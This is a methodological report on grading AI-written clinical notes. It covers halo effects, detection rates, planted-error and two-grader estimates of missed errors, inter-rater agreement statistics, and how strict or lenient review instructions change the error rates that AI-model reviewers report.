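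There seem to be no direct replications with professionals who check AI-written documents for accuracy. The nearest recent evidence is *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians chose between answers from different language models. The use of bold text and lists was significantly associated with whether an answer won, whereas length made no clear difference once the researchers had accounted for other features. Adjusting for style changed the ranking only a little, moving the top model to third place, and the scores before and after adjustment had a correlation of 0.96. This is reassuring about formatting, but the clinicians were choosing the answer they preferred, not looking for errors.

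The evidence makes some halo effect likely when professionals give a whole document an accuracy score. Its size is unknown, but it is probably smaller for graders who check each claim than for crowd workers who rely on an impression.

### Separating a halo from a real connection

A correlation between organisation and accuracy in ordinary scores cannot show whether graders are biased, because well-organised notes may actually be more accurate. A better model may produce notes that are both clearer and more accurate, and a confused consultation may lead to a note that is worse in both ways. Lohmann and colleagues' finding that real quality mattered much more than bias supports this explanation.

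An evaluator can find out by varying structure and facts independently, as Vögelin and colleagues did with organisation and overall quality. Suppose a hospital has 40 recorded consultations. For each one, it prepares four notes: well organised with correct facts, well organised with two errors, badly organised with correct facts, and badly organised with the same two errors. Each grader reads one version from each consultation, ten of each kind, so nobody sees the same case twice. Other graders read the other versions. The accuracy scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

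| | Correct facts | Two errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good structure | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Poor structure | 4.6 | 3.0 |

If structure had no influence on the accuracy scores, the two rows would differ only by chance. Instead, good structure adds 0.2 points when the facts are correct and 0.8 when they are not, an average of 0.5. The errors lower the score of a badly organised note by 1.6 points but that of a well-organised one by only 1.0, so good structure reduces the penalty by more than a third.

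The graders should also mark the errors they find, to show why tidy notes get higher accuracy scores. They may have noticed fewer errors in the tidy notes, or they may have noticed the same errors and forgiven them. More careful checking would help with the first problem, and stricter scoring rules with the second. The hospital can analyse the organisation scores in the same way to see whether factual errors lower them.

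Making the structure worse without changing the facts is hard. Moving a symptom from the history to the examination would create a third error, and deleting "because" could remove a claim about cause. It is safer to shuffle sentences within a section, remove paragraph breaks and repeat harmless details, and then have someone check that every claim still means the same thing.

### Safeguards

The best way to keep organisation from influencing the accuracy score is to grade the two in separate passes. Wu and Aji's work with crowd workers showed that separate boxes on one form are not enough. In the accuracy pass, the grader keeps the source open and labels each claim before giving any score. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting documents into single facts because a general impression has less influence on a grader who is answering a narrow question, such as one about a single dose.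 They also note that this method cannot measure coherence, so the organisation pass has to use the whole document.

Graders should normally assess accuracy in a first pass and organisation in a second, because someone who has just admired the layout may be more lenient about the facts. A grader who has just found a dangerous error may also mark the organisation down, but that mistake is usually less harmful. Graders should not begin either pass with an overall score.

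For the accuracy pass, the evaluator can put all documents into the same font and remove bolding and decorative layout. Headings have to stay with their claims, because they can change what a claim means. The grader needs the original layout for the organisation pass, because it is part of what they are scoring.

Blinding is worth doing to keep opinions about AI out of the scores, but it does not remove the halo effect, because a blinded grader can still see that a document is tidy. Giving all the documents the same formatting removes some of the clues to authorship. The evaluator should also randomise the order of the documents and, in side-by-side comparisons, which one appears on the left, because Wu and Aji found that position affected their judges' choices.

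The best way to keep the accuracy and organisation scores separate is to have different people give them. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores from one group that had looked for errors and another that had not, and the first group's scores followed the error marks more closely. An organisation grader who has never seen the source can't be influenced by errors that can be found only by checking it. That grader still needs a way to flag text whose placement may have changed its meaning, so that the accuracy grader can check it. If a small clinic has only one qualified grader, that person can do the two passes on different days, with the documents in a new order the second time.

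## Measuring how many errors the graders miss

Even a grader who checks accuracy in a separate pass, with the source open, will miss some errors. To work out how many errors the documents contain, an evaluator needs the detection rate, which is the share of the errors present that the graders find. If every error they report is real,

errors present = errors found ÷ detection rate

A scribe that makes more errors can appear more accurate if graders miss more of them. Suppose graders at hospital A find 20 errors in 100 notes, and graders at hospital B, which uses a different scribe, find 12 in 100 similar notes. If A's graders catch 80% of errors and B's catch only 30%, A's notes contain 25 errors and B's contain 40.

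Doctors' own reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, and 44% of the 141 who used an AI scribe said they found errors in 10% to 30% of its documentation. Another 16% said they corrected 10% of it or less. The doctors in this second group may have better scribes, or they may read less carefully, and the survey can't show which.

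### Tests of spotting errors

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes the test closest to grading, a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. In simulated encounters, junior clinicians read medical information written by GPT-4o and identified 15.8% of its hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians identified none. If graders of clinical notes missed errors at the same rate, the notes would contain more than six errors for every one reported.

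Graders would probably do better, because they can compare a note with the recording, whereas checking medical information depends heavily on what the reader already knows. Senior clinicians might also have found more, as Ashoo points out. More worryingly, detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose, so evaluators have reason not to assume that the errors they miss are minor.

A rating scale may reveal little when readers judge a text by its plausibility. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports an experiment at four German hospitals in which 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors said they would act on 31 of 40 true abstracts (78%) and 23 of 40 false ones (58%).

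The doctors gave the true abstracts an average accuracy score of 3.15 and the false ones 2.88, a gap that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21). Scores for structure were almost identical, at 3.23 and 3.20. Yesil argues that flawless structure overrides doctors' scepticism, citing the higher structure scores of the abstracts they chose to act on. But the doctors could also have scored structure higher in abstracts they already trusted, through a halo effect.

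### Tests of sign-off

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes an October 2026 trial in a paediatric emergency department that compared 58 discharge documents drafted by a language model with the versions clinicians signed. The clinicians had removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). Doctors can notice an error and leave it in, so they did not necessarily miss every error that remained.

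Both percentages are rough because there were only 22 errors of each kind, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain if the errors were independent. A wrongly expanded abbreviation often looks plausible. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion but left it because they knew what the abbreviation meant. Graders told to mark every error might therefore catch more wrong expansions than these clinicians did.

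The clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but that does not by itself show that they checked them carefully. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final physician-facing records, so the remaining errors were apparently not dangerous. But finding none in 58 AI-assisted records is still compatible with a true rate of such discrepancies of about 5%.

Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors when signing off on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

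*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) shows what can happen when a document has already had one good check. It counted the errors in 75 discharge summaries after speech-recognition software produced the text, again after a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and again after the doctor signed it.

| Type of error | Software's text | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
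|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 3,314 | 133 | 114 |
| Medication | 127 | 14 | 6 |
| Diagnosis | 76 | 9 | 9 |
| Symptoms | 60 | 7 | 7 |
| Physical examination | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Procedures, laboratory tests and imaging | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Other clinical information | 197 | 12 | 7 |
| Total | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |

The transcriptionists' check reduced the number of errors by 95%, but the doctors' check at signing reduced it by only a further 16%. Medication errors fell by more than half at signing, while the counts for diagnoses, symptoms, examinations, procedures and tests did not change. The doctors had a harder job because the easy errors had already been removed. They did better on 83 office notes, where the total fell from 128 errors to 53. Speech-recognition errors are often obvious nonsense, so the transcriptionists' 95% is a poor guide to how many errors people would find in fluent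 AI-written text.

### Tests of diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers usually measure it by giving people wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

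Physicians given the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which both groups had correct suggestions. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the remaining cases was about 28 points.

The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the comparison group rather than bad advice doing harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, included such a group in their trial of 111 medical students. Correct AI explanations did not significantly improve the students' diagnoses, but misleading ones made them significantly less accurate, so bad advice does do harm, at least to novices.

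All 44 physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included evaluating its output critically. The trial shows that physicians with this training remain vulnerable to automation bias. It had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't support Ashoo's claim that the training made no difference to that bias.

Experience seems to help graders catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

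These percentages do not apply to grading, because the participants were making a diagnosis rather than checking statements against a source that could settle the question. A plausible answer probably sways graders too, especially when the source is ambiguous and they have already read the draft. But the size of the effect will differ, so evaluators need to measure what share of errors their own graders catch in their own documents.

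### Estimating missed errors with planted ones

An evaluator can estimate how many errors the graders miss by planting known errors in copies of the documents and counting how many the graders find. Suppose the graders find 12 of 20 planted errors, along with 9 real ones. Their detection rate on the planted errors is 12/20, or 60%. If they are equally good at finding real errors, the 9 they found are 60% of the real total, so the documents contain about 9/0.6 = 15 real errors, of which the graders missed about 6.

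This estimate is rough because it relies on only 20 planted errors. The graders found 12 of them, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which puts the number of real errors between about 12 and 23. If the graders had found 60 out of 100 planted errors, the range would narrow to between 13 and 18. The graders also found 9 real errors, and neither range accounts for chance variation in that number.

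The method depends on several assumptions:

- The planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.
- The graders can't tell which errors someone planted, and do not search harder than usual because they expect a test.
- Every "real" error they report is an error.
- The evaluator has a complete list of the planted errors and has not created others by accident.

The assumption about difficulty is the hardest to meet, and the paediatric trial shows how much it matters. The clinicians there dealt with 24 of the 44 errors of the two kinds. If an evaluator who did not know the total had planted only unsupported additions, with the same 82% detection rate, the estimate would have been 24/0.82, or about 29 errors, 15 too few. Planting both kinds and estimating the total for each separately would have given the right answer, 18/0.82 + 6/0.27, or about 44.

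Evaluators should therefore plant the kinds of error that the system makes, including omissions, and report a detection rate for each kind. They can change a dose, swap left for right, delete "no" or remove an allergy. A second person should check that each change contradicts the source or leaves out something important. Evaluators must work on copies so that no planted error reaches a patient's record.

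Some bias will probably remain, because evaluators can plant only errors they can think of, and they tend to choose clear ones so that nobody can dispute the answer. The system may make subtle errors that nobody thought to imitate. If graders find planted errors more easily than real ones, the measured detection rate is too high and the estimate of real errors is too low.

### Estimating missed errors with two graders

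An evaluator can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people grade the same documents independently. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch has tags.

Suppose Anna finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, with 6 in common. Ben found 6 of Anna's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all errors. His 10 errors should then be about half of the total, so the total is about 20. In general, if the graders find *a* and *b* errors and have *c* in common,

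estimated total = *a* × *b* / *c*

Here the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors. Together, Anna and Ben found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so they both missed about 4. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap, especially when the overlap is small. If they had found 8 errors in common, the estimated total would be 15, and with 4 in common it would be 30.

The graders must not discuss the documents before they finish, and the evaluator has to decide correctly whether two marks refer to the same error. Every mark must also refer to a real error. If Ben marks correct statements as wrong, Anna will rarely mark the same ones, so *b* will rise without *c* rising much and the estimate will be too high. Someone should check the marks against the source before calculating the estimate.

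The calculation also assumes that Ben is no more likely to find an error that Anna found than one she missed. In practice, some errors are easy for every grader to find and others are hard. The table shows the average result for two equally good graders when a set of documents contains 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 20 | 20 | 40 |
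| Chance that a grader finds each one | 80% | 20% | 50% on average |
| Found by each grader | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both | 12.8 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 20 | 29 |

The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13.6, or about 29 errors, but the actual total is 40. The estimate is too low because the graders find many of the same easy errors, which makes each grader look more thorough than they are. The estimate completely excludes errors that nobody can find. Planted errors can't reveal those either, unless the evaluator happens to plant similar ones.

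Separate estimates for easy and hard errors are correct in this example, so it helps to calculate by type of error, provided that both graders found enough of the same errors in each type. This can't correct for differences in difficulty within a type. The estimate will also be too low if the graders share a blind spot. For example, if both use the same software to find the relevant source passages, they may both miss an error when the software shows them the wrong passage. The estimate will be too high if the graders concentrate on different kinds of error, such as Anna on drugs and Ben on dates, because they will find few of the same errors.

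An evaluator can use planted errors to check the two-grader estimate. Suppose the evaluator plants 20 errors and each grader finds 12, with 9 found by both. The formula gives 16, which is 4 too few, so the estimate for real errors is probably too low as well. Many evaluations, including Asgari and colleagues', already have two people check each document. Evaluators can then make the two-grader estimate with little extra work if they save each person's marks before anyone settles the disagreements.

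### Raising the detection rate

One trial has tested an aid that warns doctors about doubtful AI output. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models.

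Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. Its main result also averages cases with good and bad advice, so it doesn't show how many more errors the physicians noticed. In document grading, a similar signal could direct graders' attention to doubtful claims, but a green light on a false claim might make them less likely to check it.

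Evaluators could also show the relevant source passage beside each claim, give graders a checklist of specific errors such as wrong abbreviations, or shorten grading sessions. None of the trials described here measured how these changes affect the number of errors graders catch, but evaluators can test this directly with planted errors. For example, each grader could check half of the documents with the source passages displayed and half without, with the halves swapped between graders so that both conditions cover the same errors.

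If a change raises the share of planted errors that graders find from 60% to 75%, such a test needs about 150 results in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A result is one grader finding or missing one planted error. Ten graders who each face 15 errors per condition would provide that many, but results from the same grader or the same error are not fully independent, so the test may need more. The evaluator should also record how long graders take and how many correct statements they mark as wrong, because graders can find more errors by marking more of the text.

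## Why two reviews of the same documents disagree

Two reviews of the same documents can report very different error rates even if both teams work carefully. Graders who notice the same sentence may disagree about whether it is wrong, and the two teams may follow different rules about what counts as an error. Studies often summarise agreement between graders in a single statistic, but when errors are rare, the same marks can show excellent agreement on one statistic and poor agreement on another.

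### Measuring agreement when errors are rare

Suppose Anna and Ben check the same 100 sentences and flag those that the source does not support.

| | Ben flags | Ben passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna flags | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Anna passes | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94 of the 100 sentences, a percent agreement of 94%. But they both passed 92 of those 94, and they agreed on only two of the eight sentences that at least one of them flagged.

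Some of this agreement could have arisen by chance, so statisticians adjust for it. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa and AC1 differ only in how they estimate chance.

| | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905 | (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 | (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93 |

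Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is how often Anna and Ben would agree if each flagged sentences at random, at their usual rate of 5%. They would agree on 90.5% of sentences, so their actual agreement of 94% is only a small improvement. AC1 is based on the assumption that graders guess only when a sentence is hard to judge. If most sentences are easy, agreement about them is not luck, so the estimate of chance agreement should be low.

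If Anna and Ben each flagged five sentences at random, their kappa would be about 0, but their AC1 would still be about 0.90. A high AC1 is therefore almost no evidence that graders find the same errors. Kappa, however, depends heavily on how common errors are. If Anna and Ben agreed on 94 sentences but each flagged 50, their kappa would be 0.88. Comparing kappas from two studies with very different error rates is therefore risky.

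Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For Anna and Ben it is 0.37, the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it can handle any number of graders and missing ratings. On a rating scale, it can also treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

The intraclass correlation is mainly for scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between documents and how much from the graders. Some forms describe a single grader and others a panel's average. Forms also differ in whether they count it as disagreement when one grader is always a point stricter than the others, so a study should name the form it used.

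The four counts in Anna and Ben's table are the most useful thing a study can report, because readers can calculate the other figures from them. For example, agreement on flags alone is 2 × 2 / (5 + 5), or 40%. Readers can also use the counts to make the two-grader estimate of missed errors. If every flag is right, the text contains about 5 × 5 / 2 = 12.5 errors, so Anna and Ben each missed about 60% of them despite an AC1 of 0.93.

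Agreement between graders, however it is measured, doesn't show that they are right. In the study of hospital summaries, several cardiac surgeons made the same mistake about dates because they trusted the same faulty reference.

### How far clinicians agree

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the full counts in *CARE*. They needed human labels to check software they were developing to mark probable errors in AI-written medical summaries. Two clinicians independently labelled 46 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, hospital stays and chest X-rays. They decided whether the source supported each summary sentence, whether each source sentence was important, and whether the summary covered it.

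In the summaries of hospital stays, one clinician marked 12 of 228 sentences as unsupported and the other marked six, with four in common. They agreed on 95.6% of sentences, and their AC1 works out at 0.95, but their kappa was only 0.42. The table gives the kappas for all the judgements.

| Judgement | Conversations | Hospital stays | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary sentence is unsupported | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
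| The source sentence is important | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| The source sentence is missing from the summary | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| The source sentence is both important and missing | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The clinicians agreed more about which source sentences were important than about which summary sentences the source supported. This is surprising, because importance seems a matter of opinion. Part of the reason may be that unsupported sentences were rarer. Each clinician marked hundreds of source sentences as important but only a few dozen summary sentences as unsupported. The X-ray figures for unsupported sentences and omissions are especially unreliable, because neither clinician marked more than four of either. Agreement on omissions was lower than on importance or coverage alone, probably because identifying an omission requires judging both.

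Small disagreements about individual sentences added up to large disagreements about whole documents. The clinicians agreed on only 10 of 16 hospital-stay summaries when judging whether each contained any unsupported sentence. Whether the software met its target of leaving, on average, no more than 15% of important omissions unmarked also depended on whose labels were used. For the summaries of conversations, it left 6.7% unmarked according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. Both figures are rough because there were only 15 of these summaries.

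Clinicians can disagree even more when they see only the doubtful cases, without the many obviously correct sentences that would raise their agreement. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe company, in which ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged by an automated judge were genuine. The clinicians' AC1 was 0.24. Chance agreement in AC1 cannot exceed 50%, so pairs of clinicians must have given the same answer at most 62% of the time.

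Rating scales have produced some of the worst agreement. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, tested the PDQI-9 on emergency department notes, some of them written by human scribes. According to Fox and colleagues, the study had 220 notes rated twice, and the correlation between the two ratings (Pearson's *r*) was 0.07, so one rating was almost useless for predicting the other. Pearson's *r* is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, even if one rater always gives a point less.

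Walker and colleagues also reported that the form could not distinguish good notes from poor ones. That test seems to have used only 38 scores, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The low correlation is stronger evidence against the form.

Not everyone shares this view of the PDQI-9. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, which studied a different kind of note, cites earlier research in calling the form valid and highly reliable. But researchers at Suki now argue that it suits AI notes poorly. They object that its developers validated it on very few inpatient notes and that it measures overall quality instead of the errors typical of language models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality*. Suki sells a scribe, so it has an interest in how buyers measure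 quality, but Walker and colleagues had found problems with the form years before AI scribes were common. An evaluator who wants to use it should first measure how well reviewers agree on a sample of local notes.

Measuring how much scores depend on the grader requires at least two graders. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, one member of the study team gave all the PDQI-9 scores, so nobody can tell how much the scores reflect that person's taste.

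Graders probably agree more about facts than about form when they check single claims, but there is little sign of a difference when they score whole documents. Physicians who graded answers to patients' questions agreed more about correctness when they rated one sentence at a time, but much less about relevance. For whole documents, graders using the PDSQI-9 agreed almost equally on accuracy and organisation, and agreement among financial experts was close to chance on both accuracy and clarity.

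### Training, written rules and coarser scales

Graders usually train by scoring a few documents separately and then discussing the differences. In *Medical scribes*, an experienced internist and a resident did this with the PDQI-9, ten notes at a time, and reached consensus after 20 notes. This is sensible preparation, but agreement on notes they have just discussed does not show that graders will agree on new ones. The evaluator should measure agreement again on documents they have not discussed.

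Graders can agree in advance on a checklist of the facts a note must contain. Fox and colleagues report that the researchers who built PriMock57, a public set of mock British consultations, proposed such checklists in 2022 because expert graders of AI notes had disagreed substantially.

Written definitions seem to help graders agree on severity. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded how much it would matter if a note left out particular facts. Without written definitions, their kappa was 0.18. With definitions of "critical", "supporting" and "peripheral", two models reached 0.66. The definitions may not explain the whole increase, because the second test used a different pair of models and different facts.

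Two clinicians later used the same definitions to grade errors in AI notes, without seeing the model's grades. They matched the model on 25 of 32 errors (78%) and were never more than one grade away. But a clinician who called every error critical would have matched it about as often, because the model had graded 77% of all the errors in that study as critical and only one as peripheral. A better test used 20 facts spread across all three grades. One of the two clinicians matched the models on 14 of these and was one grade away on the other six, though this clinician had written the definitions.

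Evaluators sometimes merge points on a scale to improve agreement. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI scribes by Wang and colleagues, in which agreement changed when five-point ratings were converted to three-point ones. Merging points can't lower percent agreement, because scores that matched before still match, and a 4 and a 5 may now count as the same score. But it can lower kappa. If nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, merging those two points leaves almost no differences between notes for graders to agree on.

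### The same errors under strict and lenient rules

Two teams can report different error rates for the same documents if they follow different review standards, even when the graders within each team agree perfectly. Fox and colleagues measured this effect in their study of three commercial scribes, in an experiment where all the reviewers were AI models.

In the first stage of the main study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each of the 565 notes twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of failure and once for anything else. It reported 13,678 possible errors and kept the 5,898 it rated important enough. In the second stage, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each of these, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. The reviewers upheld 618, in 177 notes (31.3%). Several searches could report the same mistake, so the 618 amount to roughly 265 distinct errors.

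The scribes had no patient records, and some of their errors were invented names, sexes and dates. A record might have supplied the correct details. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

For the experiment, the researchers drew 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 possible errors. Claude Opus 5 reviewed these again with the same evidence and settings but a more lenient instruction. The strict instruction in the main study was to reject an error "if at all defensible" and whenever the reviewer was uncertain. It excluded paraphrases, justified inferences, normal documentation conventions and anything clinically immaterial. The lenient instruction was to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

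| Reviewer and instruction | Errors upheld | Share of the 1,295 | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, multiplied the number of upheld errors by 8.5. All 902 verdicts that changed went from rejected to upheld. The choice of model also mattered, with GPT-5.5 alone flagging about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude's verdicts barely changed the total.

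The instructions differ in what they define as an error as well as in how much doubt they allow, so 27.8% and 96.5% are not the lower and upper limits of one true error rate. The strict result estimates how many notes contain a mistake that is hard to defend, and the lenient one estimates how many contain anything worth correcting, so a hospital might want to know both.

The rules can also change which scribe looks worst. Under the strict review, the share of possible errors upheld was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. Under the lenient review, a different scribe came last, and its share was only about 1.2 times as high as the best scribe's.

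People might respond less strongly to a change of instruction than a language model does, and this experiment did not test clinicians with both versions. The companion paper by Fox and colleagues cites a similar result from another automated reviewer. Vachhani and colleagues, who also work for a vendor, ran one hallucination checker twice on the same 100 notes. Counting clinically reasonable inferences as supported cut the measured hallucination rate from 35.2% to 9.1%.

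### Which errors survive a strict review

The strict reviewers in the main study upheld some kinds of error much more often than others.

| Kind of error | Possible errors reviewed | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measured value | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
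| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

Reviewers can settle the kinds of error at the top of the table by checking the text, as when the transcript gives a dose of 5 mg and the note gives 10 mg. The kinds at the bottom require a judgement about what the note should have contained, where that content belonged or how much certainty was justified. A reviewer who must dismiss a reported error whenever the note's choice is defensible can nearly always defend a misplaced sentence, because many layouts are acceptable. This happened in the dispute about plans under the heading "Assessment".

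Misplaced text was also the category most affected by the change of instruction. In the 115-note sample, the strict review upheld 4.3% of these errors and the lenient review 88.5%. Most reviewers would move a misplaced sentence if asked to tidy the note, but they might not call it an error. A strict review will therefore count few of these faults, even if misplaced text is one of its error categories.

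Some kinds of error are rarely upheld in a strict review but can still be dangerous. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it, and another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. Of the study's 46 upheld findings of these kinds, the model graded 44 critical.

Reviews also need a rule about facts that appear in the wrong section. When GPT-5.5 re-examined 40 omissions that the reviewers had rejected, it attributed ten of the rejections to the fact appearing elsewhere in the note. Other researchers have used a scheme that requires each fact to be in a particular section. The same note would have more omissions under their rule, because a fact such as an allergy would count as missing if it appeared only in the history.

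### What clinicians thought of the rejected errors

Two clinicians checked samples of the strict reviewers' decisions without knowing which errors the models had upheld. One is an author of the study, and the other had no part in it. They were given the full note and transcript for each error.

| | Upheld by the models | Rejected by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Author | 20 of 21 judged genuine | 9 of 9 judged genuine |
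| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 judged genuine | 4 of 4 judged genuine |

The two clinicians therefore thought that most of the upheld errors were real. They also both thought that every rejected error was genuine. The researchers had picked these from the errors that the models rated highly important but still rejected. On these cases, the clinicians' standard was closer to the lenient instruction than to the strict one, which supports the researchers' view that 31.3% is a cautious figure.

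The clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 reported errors they saw. They may have been inclined to accept whatever someone had flagged, and the samples included no deliberately false errors to test this. They also judged different errors, so nobody can calculate how often they agreed. Other doctors might not have accepted the same 45, since the ten clinicians in Bergman and colleagues' study often disagreed.

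The physician author's answers in another session suggest the opposite. The question there was whether the study should have counted ten omissions that the models had rejected. The physician answered for eight and agreed with the rejection every time. The change of question may not explain the difference, because the errors were also different and most items showed only part of the note. But the same person looked lenient in one session and strict in the other, so either session alone would have given a misleading picture of their standard.

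Clinicians may also apply a different standard when they have to find errors themselves. Fox and colleagues cite another study from Bergman's company in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms, but clinicians who find few errors unaided might still accept many that are pointed out to them. Studies should therefore state whether graders searched for errors or checked suggested ones.

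### Why published audits report different errors

Human audits of AI-written notes consistently find that omissions are the most common error, but they report different omission rates. Fox and colleagues compared their results with three of these audits, including one by Anderson and colleagues that tested five scribe platforms on 14 simulated visits.

| Audit | How reviewers identified errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
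|---|---|---|
| *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* | Two clinical experts compared notes with a list of key facts | 86.3% |
| Biro and colleagues, product A | Residents looked for errors in notes of scripts they had read aloud, and two reviewers classified them | 83% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reviewers graded notes against a list for each case | 76.3% |
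| Biro and colleagues, product B | Same as product A | 54% |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models searched for errors and then tried to refute them | 23.1% |

The strict reviewers in the newest study upheld fabrications at four times the rate of omissions, so the 23.1% does not show that the scribes rarely left things out. If the reviewers had upheld both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category. The human reviewers in the other audits decided for themselves what a note should contain, and none of these audits measured how much that affected the results.

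Fox and colleagues argue that differences between reviewers could produce a spread as large as the one among the human audits, which ranged from 54% to 86%. In their experiment, omissions made up 22.3% of the errors that Claude Opus 5 upheld under the strict instruction and 33.9% of those that GPT-5.5 upheld. The higher figure is about 1.5 times the lower one in the experiment and about 1.6 times in the audits. But the gap is only 11.6 percentage points in the experiment, compared with 32 in the audits, which weakens the argument.

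Strictness alone does not seem to explain the spread either. Switching Claude Opus 5 from strict to lenient multiplied the number of errors by 8.5, but the share that were omissions rose only from 22.3% to 28.2%. The way reviewers search may matter more. A grader with a list of expected facts will record an omission for every fact missing from the note, but may pay less attention to an invented detail not on the list. Real differences between products probably matter too, because the same team using the same method found that omissions made up 83% of errors for one scribe and 54% for another.

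Differences in the unit of measurement can also make reviews seem to disagree when they don't. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the pilot where physicians graded their own drafts, although omissions made up a small share of all errors in the newer study. The match may be a coincidence, because the physicians could compare the drafts with their memories of the visits, while the models had only the transcripts.

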